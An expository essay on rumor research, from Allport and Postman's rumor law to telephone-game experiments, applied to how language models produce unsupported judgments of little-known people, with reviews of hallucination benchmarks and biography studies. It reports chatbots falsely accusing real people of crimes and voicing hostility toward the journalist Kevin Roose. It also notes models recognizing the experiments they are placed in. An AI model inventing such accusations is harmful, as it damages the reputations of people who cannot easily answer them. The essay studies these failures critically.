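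In 1953 a researcher named Chorus proposed adding the public's critical sense to the law. The simplest version divides the product by this critical sense, so the treasurer's 72 would fall to 36 if her neighbors became twice as critical. Donovan (2007) reports in *How Idle is Idle Talk?* that Chorus also said critical people don't necessarily stop a rumor, but their checking tends to make it more accurate.

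The law treats ambiguity as a condition that exists before the rumor starts, but Donovan makes the more basic objection that the people talking often create it themselves. She studied newsgroups where people discussed stories of children kidnapped and disguised at shopping malls and theme parks. When skeptics pointed out the lack of evidence, believers replied that nobody could know how many children had disappeared this way. Donovan calls this protective uncertainty, because it protects the story from anyone who might check it. She also discusses the 1969 rumor that Paul McCartney had died three years earlier and been replaced by a look-alike. There was plenty of evidence that he was alive, but believers took the denials as part of a cover-up.

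If Donovan is right, a rumor may cause high ambiguity as well as result from it, so finding the two together doesn't show which came first. Elections are a good example, even though *A Model to Measure the Spread Power of Rumors* uses one to show that rumor ends when ambiguity does. In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) describe their team's work on unsupported claims about American elections, including claims about the results. An official result doesn't end the talk among people who distrust the officials. Allport and Postman could fairly reply that distrust was one of their three sources of ambiguity, but this makes their law harder to refute, because any rumor that survives good evidence can then count as proof that people distrusted the evidence.

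Researchers still use the law more often than they test it. Spiro and Starbird built it into a tool for helping election officials judge which rumors will spread, along with other factors such as trust, novelty and emotion. They show that the tool fits the panic of 1954, when people around Seattle noticed pits in their windshields and some blamed hydrogen bomb tests. But anyone could probably fit that many factors to a famous rumor afterwards, so successful predictions would be better evidence. *The Moderation of Human Characteristics in the Control Mechanisms of Rumours*, a study of food rumors in China, multiplies scores for importance and ambiguity, which assumes the law is correct. It also gives the highest ambiguity scores to rumors containing some real information, on the ground that these mislead people most, but that isn't what Allport and Postman meant by ambiguity.

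*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* reports an experiment with Chinese readers that did vary ambiguity, using false claims that were vague about their source or their numbers. Neither kind of vagueness significantly changed how willing people were to share the claims. A vague source raised willingness by an estimated 0.21 points, from about 3.1, with a standard error of 0.17, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. Readers were clearly less willing to share a claim they had rejected, which again suggests that belief affects sharing. This isn't a direct test of the law, because a vaguely worded claim differs from a lack of evidence about what happened. ChatGPT's statement that Holmen was sentenced to 21 years, for example, was precise but had no evidence to support it.

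### Rumor and gossip

The law is about rumor, but "Is she honest?" sounds more like gossip. *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) defines a rumor as an unverified statement that people pass around to make sense of an unclear or threatening situation. It defines gossip as talk that evaluates individuals, usually when they are absent, and helps people form and keep social ties. For example, a newcomer at work might hear that Harry is touchy and Sally is amiable, and so learn whom to approach and that the speaker is friendly.

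Gossip may rest on solid evidence, whereas a rumor by definition doesn't, though it can still be true. People also treat rumors as more urgent than gossip, and a rumor needn't be about a person. Much gossip is unflattering. DiFonzo and Bordia cite a sample from a college campus in which 68% of gossip was meant to shame its target and 2% to praise, though they mention another study that found otherwise.

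Rumor and gossip can overlap, as DiFonzo and Bordia say of talk about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. The question about the treasurer combines them. It asks for an evaluation of an absent person, as gossip does, but it arises the way rumors do, because the user wants to decide about a loan and has no reliable evidence. The rumors about the four schoolgirls and the community worker also mixed the two.

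The distinction affects how much we can learn from the law about character judgments. Steele and colleagues report Rosnow's view that people freely spread titillating gossip they don't find credible, because they think little depends on it. Low importance makes people less careful with such gossip. A chatbot might call someone "evasive" in this way, when a user is idly curious and nothing in the conversation calls for care.

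### Applying the law to models

The comparison with models is a hypothesis in which thin evidence about a person corresponds to ambiguity, and pressure to answer corresponds to importance. The pressure may come from a user who insists on yes or no, or from training that favored answers over "I don't know". If the two factors multiply, models should make up most of their judgments when the evidence is thin and they are under pressure to answer, and few when they have good evidence or are free to say they don't know.

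To test this, a researcher could ask a model about two treasurers, one mentioned only in two newsletter notices and one whose honesty a published investigation had examined at length. Half of the questions would invite the model to say if it didn't know, and half would demand a verdict. If the hypothesis is right, demanding a verdict should increase unsupported verdicts much more for the first treasurer. The stronger prediction, that a model under no pressure would give no unsupported verdicts, is hard to apply because any question puts some pressure on a model to answer. ChatGPT, for example, accused Holmen of murder in reply to a neutral question about who he was.

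How much has been written about a person is also a poor measure of ambiguity, because ambiguity depends on the evidence for the particular question, as the accusation against Mark Walters showed.

Pressure and importance can also vary separately. If a user mentions that she is about to lend the treasurer her savings, the question becomes more important, but a model might respond with more caution, as people sometimes do when a false rumor could cause serious harm. A user who demands a one-word answer out of boredom adds pressure without making the question more important. Experiments that reward answers or use loaded questions change the pressure, so they can't show on their own how a model responds when the stakes rise for the user.

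The law also predicts how much people talk, but a chatbot replies whenever someone prompts it. Allport and Postman's R doesn't measure how often those replies contain an unsupported judgment, which is what matters for the treasurer. Schachter and Burdick's finding about new rumors is more relevant to that question.

The law also doesn't predict what people will invent. Of 1,000 rumors collected across the United States in 1942, 66% were hostile to some group and only 2% were hopeful. Donovan cites a study of the Nigerian civil war that found mostly hopeful rumors and relatively few hostile ones. Both wars must have given people plenty of ambiguity and importance, so something else determined whether their rumors were hostile or hopeful. It may have been what people already believed. Shibutani describes German soldiers who met unexpected resistance when they invaded Belgium in 1914. Rumors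 spread among them that priests were inciting the population to murder, because they interpreted events through what they believed about French irregular fighters in the war of 1870. A model might similarly fill a gap about the treasurer with what its training text usually says about treasurers, which would explain the content of an accusation better than ambiguity or pressure could.

The biggest difference is that importance seems to work largely through anxiety in people, and nobody has shown that a model has anything comparable that makes it answer. Models could still follow the same pattern for another reason, such as training that makes a direct answer the likely continuation of a direct question. This is a little more plausible because the law came from McGregor's work on individuals' predictions, which resemble a chatbot's answers more than talk in a crowd does. But the evidence from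 wartime and schools can't establish this, because it all comes from people who could be afraid.

People who hear a rumor can also ask others about it, and someone in the village may know the treasurer well enough to object. When a landlord asks a chatbot about her, no one who knows her is there to dispute the answer.

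## What happens to judgments of people as they are retold

People often change a claim about someone when they pass it on. A choir member might tell a friend, "The treasurer seemed a bit evasive about the accounts on Tuesday, but she was in a hurry." After a few more conversations, people may be saying that the treasurer is hiding something, even though nobody has lied.

Psychologists study such changes by having each person repeat a story to the next, as in the children's game of telephone, and comparing the last version with the first. Allport and Postman ran the best-known series of these experiments. As their 1945 paper, which Schramm reprinted, describes, they projected a detailed picture, such as one of a battle or a subway car, onto a screen while six or seven volunteers waited in the next room. The first volunteer came in and stood where the screen wasn't visible, while someone described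 about twenty details of the picture. The first volunteer repeated the description to the second, the second to the third, and so on, in front of an audience that could still see the picture.

More than forty groups took part, including students, army trainees, police officers and schoolchildren. In the 11 experiments that Allport and Postman used for their count, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, even though each person repeated the description almost immediately. Most of the loss came early. By the end, the account was so short that people could repeat it nearly by heart.

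### Losing detail and filling gaps

Allport and Postman called this loss of detail leveling. The details that survive stand out more, which they called sharpening. In one series, a remark about a man "remonstrating" with a boy who was stealing passed down the whole chain unchanged, apparently because the word is unusual. Sharpening also includes explanations people add to make sense of a story. One volunteer who heard a garbled account of a subway scene concluded there must have been an accident, and the next people in the chain accepted this and emphasized it.

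In assimilation, tellers bend a story toward what they expect or care about. They moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner, because Americans were used to the phrase "corner drugstore". They turned a Red Cross truck full of explosives into one carrying medical supplies. When police officers retold a scene that included a policeman, they centered their account on him and took his side.

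The remark about the treasurer could change in all these ways. Leveling might remove the detail that she was in a hurry, and sharpening would then leave "evasive" as the point of the story. A judgment may outlast the evidence for it simply because it is shorter. Assimilation might then turn evasiveness into theft, because people have heard of treasurers who steal.

### The razor that changed hands

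One of the pictures showed a white man holding a razor while he argued with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the final report had the Black man holding the razor, and in several of them he was threatening the white man with it. Google's summary may have moved Larry Hall's crimes to Jimmy Keene in a similar way.

A chain can go wrong this often even if most of its members are careful. If each of six people had an 11% chance of moving the razor to the wrong man, and nobody moved it back, about half the chains would end with him holding it. The 11% is only an illustration, because Allport and Postman reported how many chains went wrong, not how many people moved the razor.

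Later writers have often misreported this experiment. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Spreading Rumors*, presents the result as a change in people's memories of the event. A blog post, *Allport and postman* (2015), says that participants recalled the picture wrongly, but it also reproduces the objection by the psychologists Molly Treadway and Michael McCloskey that such accounts distort the study's procedure and implications. The volunteers never saw the picture, so the experiment can show that a description changes as people repeat it, but not that eyewitnesses misremember what they saw. This makes it more relevant to chatbots, which also work from descriptions of people.

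Allport and Postman thought that some volunteers might have put the razor in the Black man's hand out of hostility to Black people, but that others could have made the same mistake without any hostility, because the armed Black man was a cliché of the time. A language model could make it for the same reason, since clichés are common in the text it learns from. The volunteers' own interests also affected their retellings. For example, Black volunteers almost always avoided mentioning anyone's color.

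Unlike people in ordinary life, the laboratory volunteers couldn't question the person who spoke to them. The audience also made them cautious, and they gave about twice as many details without one. Allport and Postman expected real rumors to change even more, because their volunteers were trying to be accurate and had no stake in the story. Yet the rumor that Schachter and Burdick planted in a girls' school spread without any distortion, possibly because a short rumor has few details to lose. If so, a judgment as short as "She is evasive" could spread through a whole village unchanged.

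### Losing the source

People also change where a story seems to come from. Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020), in *It happened to a friend of a friend*, gave participants an alarming rumor, such as one about a bear that had escaped from a zoo, and asked them to warn their best friend. The best friend then asked how they knew. Some participants had heard the rumor from a friend, who had heard it from another friend, whose father worked at the zoo. Most left out at least one of these people when they answered. Those who mentioned the zoo worker tended to describe him as a friend's father rather than a friend's friend's father. Most of the others said only that a friend had told them.

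Participants dropped a credible source, such as the zoo worker, in 36.5% of the retellings in which they had received one. They invented a credible source in only 3.1% of the retellings in which they hadn't. Readers also found a rumor more believable when the chain of sources was shorter. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated rumors from a credible friend of a friend 4.11 on average, compared with 3.33 when the credible source was one step further away. The difference was smaller when Altay and colleagues repeated the comparison (3.68 against 3.19).

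None of these rumors accused a named person, but the same habit could hurt the treasurer. A listener who knows that the story started with one member's impression on a Tuesday can discount it or ask that member about it. Both are much harder if the listener hears only "A friend says she's evasive."

In Altay and colleagues' simulations, mentions of a rumor's credible source nearly disappeared when each person heard the rumor from only one other person. They survived when each person heard it from at least three, because if one teller left the source out, another could still mention it. Experiments with language models usually use single chains, where later models can't recover a detail once one model drops it.

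### Chains of models

In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had language models retell stories and found that the models favored negative, social and stereotype-consistent content, much as people do. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) notes that nobody retrained the models between retellings, so they must have had these preferences from the start. But those models are long out of date, and a newer experiment had different results.

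Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 steps, and ran each chain 100 times. At each step, the model received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. A 195-word news article about library repairs shrank to about 50 words, and an average of 8.8 of its 26 details (34%) survived. Allport and Postman's volunteers kept a similar share, 30%, but they lost the rest in five or six retellings, while the model took about 20.

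Every retelling kept the name of the town. Half of the hedges, such as the warning that costs were "likely to increase", were gone after one retelling, and quotations disappeared almost as quickly. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that a tentative claim can become a plain assertion by the end of a chain of retellings.

Another of their experiments shows that claims can also become weaker. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten had moved to about 4.4, with the hesitant versions gaining up to 1.78 points and the confident ones losing up to 2.60. If judgments of people behave the same way, "She may possibly have been a little evasive" would become firmer, while "She is beyond doubt a thief" would become milder.

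Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't test judgments of people. Their closest test used social media posts in which someone announces a move to a new job. Each post expressed a different emotion, and a model later judged which emotion was strongest.

| Original emotion | Still strongest after 100 steps | After a final rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
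| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The disgusted post was full of moral condemnation, so it is the most relevant to judgments of character. Its disgust almost always disappeared, and by the end of the chain, 61% of its versions mainly expressed hope. Anger survived the chain but often turned into hope in the final rewrite. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that the model treats being helpful to a human reader as being positive.

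This is very different from the wartime rumors, most of which were hostile. But a milder claim can be just as harmful. People who read the texts from the end of the chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them. A landlord might dismiss a furious post about the treasurer but take seriously a calm report that members have concerns about her openness.

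### How much the instructions matter

Some of the shortening in these results is due to the models' instructions. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the "important parts", which encourages a model to leave things out.

An earlier experiment had nearly the opposite problem. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) passed ten stories along a chain of 15 model agents to look for a "rumor chain effect", in which messages become distorted and shorter. According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of 576 such simulations, the experiment instructed its agents to pass on the information "as accurately as possible". When the reviewers reran the chain without those words, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster, so the instruction had hidden some of the distortion. Allport and Postman gave their volunteers almost the same instruction and also thought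 it made the reports more accurate.

The reviewers also told one group of agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and found no statistically significant difference between this group and the agents given no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079). Because the result was close to significance, it is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike. The rerun measured only how similar the messages were in meaning, and that score falls whether "evasive" turns into "dishonest" or into "shy".

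In another simulation, the instructions had exaggerated the effect by telling agents who heard fake news to show confirmation bias, a tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. When the reviewers removed that line, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%, and many asked for independent verification. The agents were most skeptical of scientific falsehoods, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, because they could reject these using basic geography. A model can't use general knowledge like this to check whether the treasurer is evasive, so this skepticism would protect her much less.

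A further problem is that models often recognize the experiment. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six recent models given the instructions from the simulations correctly identified what was being studied 65.2% of the time. A model that recognizes the telephone game may produce the distortions that textbooks describe, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Kevin Roose and gossip between chatbots

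Some philosophers think that chatbots already spread judgments of people to one another outside the laboratory. Their main example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter whose article about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, went viral. In a later account quoted by Longreads, Roose said that for months readers sent him screenshots in which chatbots seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. He also described a user asking a version of Meta's Llama 3, more than a year after the Sydney story, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" The model replied with a rant of several paragraphs that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame* reports that other chatbots described his writing as sensational and accused him of poor journalistic ethics.

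These replies are documented, though mostly in screenshots that readers chose to send, and their cause is disputed. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024), Roose guessed that the systems had learned to link his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot and so treated him as a threat. The web developer Bjarnason suggests, more simply, that people online often say they hate Roose and the models repeat it. The wording of the question to Llama 3 may also have mattered, since it assumed that the model had feelings about Roose that might have changed.

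In *AI Gossip*, Krueger and Osler (2025) argue that the chatbots were gossiping. On their account, gossip involves a speaker, a hearer and an absent person whom the speaker judges, usually harshly. They argue that a chatbot's output can create the closeness people partly seek from gossip, even though the chatbot has no wish for it. Companies give chatbots a friendly tone and a memory of earlier conversations, which encourage users to trust them, and a user who trusts a chatbot may also believe what it says about other people. This part of the argument is plausible and doesn't depend on where the judgment came from.

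Their bolder claim is that chatbots gossip with each other. They write that only chatbots had accused Roose of being manipulative or sensational, and that these accusations had been passing unnoticed from some bots into the training data of others. They call such gossip "feral" because no listener is there to object when a claim about someone becomes hard to believe, so they think it can grow more and more exaggerated.

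The route through training data is a conjecture. A chatbot would have to produce an accusation, someone would have to publish it, and a company would have to include that page in its training data. A later model would then have to learn the accusation from that page rather than from something a person wrote. The screenshots show only the first step. It is also hard to believe that no human critic called such a widely read article sensational. If some did, Bjarnason's explanation would need fewer assumptions, though Bjarnason doesn't count such critics either. Searching the training text could help settle the question, but companies seldom publish that text.

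The experiments with chains of models support only part of what Krueger and Osler predict. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, judgments could become more certain as hedges and sources disappeared and hesitant claims became firmer, but extreme claims became milder rather than stronger. Those chains also passed messages directly from one model to the next, whereas in training, a single sentence about Roose would be only one influence among everything else written about him.

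The treasurer is at greater risk from models passing judgments directly to one another, because hardly anyone would publish a chatbot's answer about her. A letting agency, for example, might use one model to search for applicants, another to summarize the results and a third to score the applicants. If the first wrote that she "may have been evasive, according to one member", the third might receive only the word "evasive".

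None of this explains where a judgment comes from when there was nothing to retell. Allport and Postman started each chain with a real picture, and Ghafouri and Ferrara started theirs with a written text. Nobody has found an earlier account of the murders that ChatGPT attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen. The volunteer who inferred a subway accident also filled a gap with a plausible event, but had a garbled description to work from, while Holmen's question gave ChatGPT only his name.

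## Biographies of rarely mentioned people

When a user asks a chatbot who someone is, the model may have only the name and what it learned in training. Researchers have studied this by asking models for biographies of famous and obscure people and checking each statement. These tests cover jobs, dates and awards much more than character, but they show how accuracy changes when less has been written about someone.

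### Checking a biography one fact at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that many later tests use. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three chatbots for a biography of each. Annotators split every biography into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information. Other annotators looked for each fact in Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a biography is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports:

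score = supported facts ÷ all facts

A model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote. Replies in which the model declined to answer don't count either way.

Suppose a chatbot writes five facts about the choir's treasurer, and an annotator checks them against the two notices instead of Wikipedia.

| Fact | Do the notices support it? |
|---|---|
| She is the choir's treasurer. | Yes |
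| She ran the raffle at the summer concert. | Yes |
| She has lived in the village since 1998. | No |
| She used to work as a bookkeeper. | No |
| She is respected. | Unclear |

The first four facts are easy to label, but the fifth, "She is respected," isn't. One annotator might think that winning an election shows respect and give a score of 3/5, or 60%. Another might want more evidence and give 2/5, or 40%. A third might drop the statement as an opinion and give 2/4, or 50%. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. "She is respected" doesn't meet this assumption, although Min and colleagues chose biographies because they considered them objective enough to meet it.

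The method also gives every fact the same weight. If the chatbot had written "She stole from her last employer" instead of "She used to work as a bookkeeper", the score would be the same.

Min and colleagues' test did include some judgments. They examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, and classed five as subjective. In one, the chatbot copied a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman and presented it as fact. Another of the 30 was the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, which his Wikipedia page doesn't mention. That claim can be checked in principle, but it also makes him sound generous, so a biography can imply a judgment about someone without using a word like "generous".

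In early 2023, 58% of the statements in ChatGPT's biographies had support. The share was 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text and 16% for those mentioned least. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

All three chatbots were also less accurate toward the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies start with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. A verdict on the person at the end of a biography therefore comes where these chatbots were least accurate.

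### Whether rarity causes the errors

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested models on trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Models might do worse on rare subjects simply because questions about them are harder.

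Questions with few relevant documents don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant text did best on them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents significantly lowered accuracy on questions that had originally had many. It made little difference on questions that had only a few, because both versions did badly on those. The second version had 30% less training, but was only slightly worse overall. The experiment is good evidence that a lack of text causes errors, at least for trivia.

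Accuracy also depends on whether the text contains the fact in question. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. This fits the case of Mark Walters, who was falsely accused even though he was well documented.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked ten models roughly 14,000 questions and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each subject was. The best version of GPT-3 answered 35% correctly overall, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Much smaller models got 15% or 16% of those right. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects.

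Even some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The models were fairly accurate about countries no matter how obscure the subject was, apparently because names contain clues. They also tended to give the most common answer, such as red for questions about color. Similarly, ChatGPT may have guessed that Arve Hjalmar Holmen came from Trondheim.

Neither study shows that a model without the answer will make one up, because both counted "I don't know" as wrong, just like an invented answer. A theory about facts seen only once in training offers a possible explanation for why a model would guess at all.

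### Newer models

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, applied a version of the FActScore method to newer models, including GPT-5. They asked the models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. None of these are people, so the results are only indirect evidence about biographies. The table gives the share of facts in English answers that the subject's own Wikipedia page supported.

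| Subject | GPT-5, common | GPT-5, rare | Llama 3 8B, common | Llama 3 8B, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 58% | 25% |
| Disasters | 88% | 63% | 72% | 43% |
| Cars | 77% | 63% | 53% | 32% |

GPT-5 did better than the much smaller Llama model on every row, but was still clearly less accurate on rare subjects than on common ones. It also scored far higher on rare rivers than ChatGPT did on the rarest people in 2023, though the two tests used different subjects and automatic checkers.

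The size of the gap depends partly on the evidence the checker is given. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall, and the checker marked this unsupported when given only the storm's own page but supported when also given other Wikipedia pages. With the extra pages, GPT-5's gap between common and rare subjects shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters, and from 14 to 8 for cars. But it shrank mainly because scores for common subjects fell, which suggests that the extra pages sometimes led the checker to make mistakes. It is therefore clearer that rare subjects score lower than how much lower they score.

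Braslavski and colleagues' comparison of river lengths avoids part of this problem. They checked the lengths that models gave against Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least popular, even though these were generally shorter.

The models also used a smaller range of words when they wrote about rarely mentioned rivers and disasters, though the difference was very small for cars. One likely reason is that they used stock descriptions, as a model might with the treasurer.

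Even the rare subjects in this test had a reasonable amount written about them. Braslavski and colleagues left out very short Wikipedia pages because those pages contain too little to check answers against. Far more has been written about the Yare in England, one of their rare rivers, than about the treasurer.

### Names that belong to nothing

A language model may treat a name that rarely appears in its training text much like one that never appears. Jung and Gonen (2026) studied this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones to create, for example, a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and a field called "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Any answer that treats such a name as real is a hallucination by their definition, so nobody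 has to check individual facts.

Six widely used open models answered wrongly 16% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 33% of the time when asked what it meant. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated in 73% of its answers overall, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models weren't reliably better. In a smaller test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 invented meanings for 51% of the terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version.

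Jung and Gonen then measured how often models abstained on invented and real names in each of 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names. Abstention on invented names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322). So a model that makes things up about invented names is also likely to do so about rare real ones, though the correlation doesn't show that it does so equally often.

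Jung and Gonen removed the names of people, so it isn't clear that the result applies to such names. "Entermolecule chemistry" sounds odd, which may help a model detect that something is wrong. Almost any first name and surname sound plausible together, and someone probably has that name. A question about the treasurer therefore gives a model less indication that it lacks information.

Models can also make false statements when they decline to answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models declined and found that 17% still contained false information about something related. A chatbot might say that it has no information about the treasurer and then make a false statement about her choir.

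Stronger models may be more careful. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models encyclopedia-style articles about invented subjects and asked whether they contained hallucinations. The stronger models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, more often expressed uncertainty. But the models were judging finished articles, and it is easier to doubt an article than to express doubt when a user asks directly for a biography.

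### A man who checked his own biography

The person described can often tell whether an unsupported statement is false when Wikipedia can't settle it. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher with no known namesakes, asked models for his biography and marked the errors. The full table lists 33 models, though the abstract gives the number as 29. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1, released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, made two errors, Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine.

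Most of the invented details would suit a successful academic. Models listed the wrong universities, the wrong PhD supervisor, research groups that don't exist and prizes he never won. Grok 4 listed photography as one of his interests. He writes that he has many interests but photography isn't one of them, which an outside annotator could not have determined from public documents.

The 13 perfect results are encouraging, but they don't show that these models are safe to ask about anyone. Monperrus asked each model only one question about one man. Models that write less also have fewer chances to make a mistake. The shortest answer, from a small version of GPT-5, was about an eighth as long as the longest, which was almost entirely invented. Qwen3-235B wrote only that no widely known person had the man's name.

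Monperrus calls himself representative of average individuals because he isn't widely known. He is little known compared with celebrities, but as a researcher he has papers, software and university pages under his name, while the treasurer has two notices. Monperrus's results probably describe people with a modest professional record better than people with almost none.

People can also check facts about themselves more reliably than judgments of their character. Monperrus can correct a wrong birth date, but the treasurer can't settle whether she is evasive by giving her own view.

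### Errors that fame doesn't explain

If models go wrong mainly because they prefer famous people, they should be most likely to confuse an obscure person with a famous one. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. In their example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model that picks Einstein has ignored the fact that rules him out.

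Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it had the relevant knowledge, since it had correctly answered two separate questions about the decisive fact. With more reasoning, its error rate fell to 6%.

Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame from the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. Every model they tested made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for fame would produce. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong in 8.2% of those cases, compared with 13.5% of the others.

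Hu and colleagues suggest that the models are misled by associations, such as those between a scientist and an institution, award, role or field. They didn't measure how often these associations appear in training text, so this remains their interpretation. The design of the questions may be a simpler explanation. The decisive fact rules out the wrong scientist, so a model must have learned enough about that scientist to apply it, and models learn more about famous people. If so, the result is compatible with the studies of rare facts.

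All the scientists had Wikipedia pages, and the models had to choose one of two names, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models invent things about unknown people. But a model with no facts about the treasurer could still be misled by associations with her village or surname.

### What web search changes

Search can help a lot when the answer is in a document. Hu and colleagues also ran their questions with both scientists' profiles in the prompt, which is roughly what a perfect search would provide. The highest error rate fell from 37% to 3.4%, and most of the models made no errors.

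OpenAI tested GPT-5 and an older model, o3, on the FActScore biographies with web browsing switched on. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering had a hallucination rate of 1.0%, compared with 5.7% for o3. Because both models could browse, the difference doesn't show how much browsing helps. Everyone in the original FActScore set also has a Wikipedia page that a search could find.

Web search works less well when there is little to find about a person. In the original FActScore study, PerplexityAI, the chatbot that searched the web, scored 71.5% overall, higher than ChatGPT, but its score fell by half from the most to the least frequently mentioned people. Its citations were little help in spotting errors, because they appeared in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

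Search looks more helpful in the results of Mallen and colleagues. A small model given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat the much larger GPT-3 on the least popular subjects. For popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models worse because the paragraph was misleading. These results may differ from PerplexityAI's because the tasks were different. Mallen and colleagues asked for single facts that their database contained, while a biography needs dozens, and a short page about an obscure person may contain only a few.

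Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often decline to answer questions about invented names, probably because the search returns no matches. They argue that a rare term is more dangerous, because the search returns some matches and the model may still make up the rest. They didn't measure this, but it fits the treasurer's situation. Her two notices confirm that she exists, which may encourage a model to write a full biography.

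Namesakes make the problem worse. Braslavski and colleagues found that shared names become more common as subjects become less popular, and English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. People also share names, but without the labels Wikipedia adds to its titles to tell subjects apart. If a search for the treasurer mostly returns pages about her namesake who was fined, those pages may make the model's answer worse.

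A chatbot can attribute other people's acts to someone even when they don't share a name. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot said the German journalist Martin Bernklau had confessed to child abuse. Magnussen and Böhme recount that it also called him a con man who defrauded widows and an escapee from a psychiatric institution, and gave out his phone number and home address. Bernklau had reported on those crimes as a court journalist. A filter on his name later stopped the chatbot from discussing him, which ended the accusations but also made his work harder to find.

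### What models store about a person

An audit can look for facts stored in a model without asking it to write anything. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents one to help people who want a company to delete their data. They need to know what the model associates with them, and a chatbot's answer may be a guess.

To test a fact such as a person's occupation, the audit completes the sentence "[Name]'s occupation is…" with the true occupation and 100 others, and measures the probability the model assigns to each version. Some occupations are likely for anyone, so the audit subtracts the likelihood of the same value when "This person" replaces the name. It also corrects for names that look similar, because a model might guess someone's language or citizenship from the name alone. If the true value still ranks first, the audit counts the fact as stored.

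Staufer tested Llama 3.1 8B on the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. Across 11 wordings of each fact, the model ranked the true value first 38.8% of the time for the well-known people and 22.4% of the time for the others. When a fact counted as correct if any one wording succeeded, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. A model that gives no correct facts about someone in one conversation may therefore give one in another.

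The larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse on the lesser-known people, at 18.7%. Another model, Mistral Small, had no stored facts for 46 of them. Even these people have entries in Wikidata, so models would probably score lower still on someone like the treasurer.

An audit like this would be a poor defense against invented judgments, because it needs a true value to look for. Staufer's collection includes the property "convicted of", but someone with no convictions has no true value to rank. If Holmen had requested such an audit, it might have found his city, but nobody would have had a reason to test for murder. A researcher could adapt the method by checking whether words such as "dishonest" become unusually likely after a particular name. If they don't, and the chatbot still calls the treasurer dishonest, deleting data about her won't solve the problem, because the judgment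 didn't come from anything stored about her in the model.

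## Why facts seen only once produce errors

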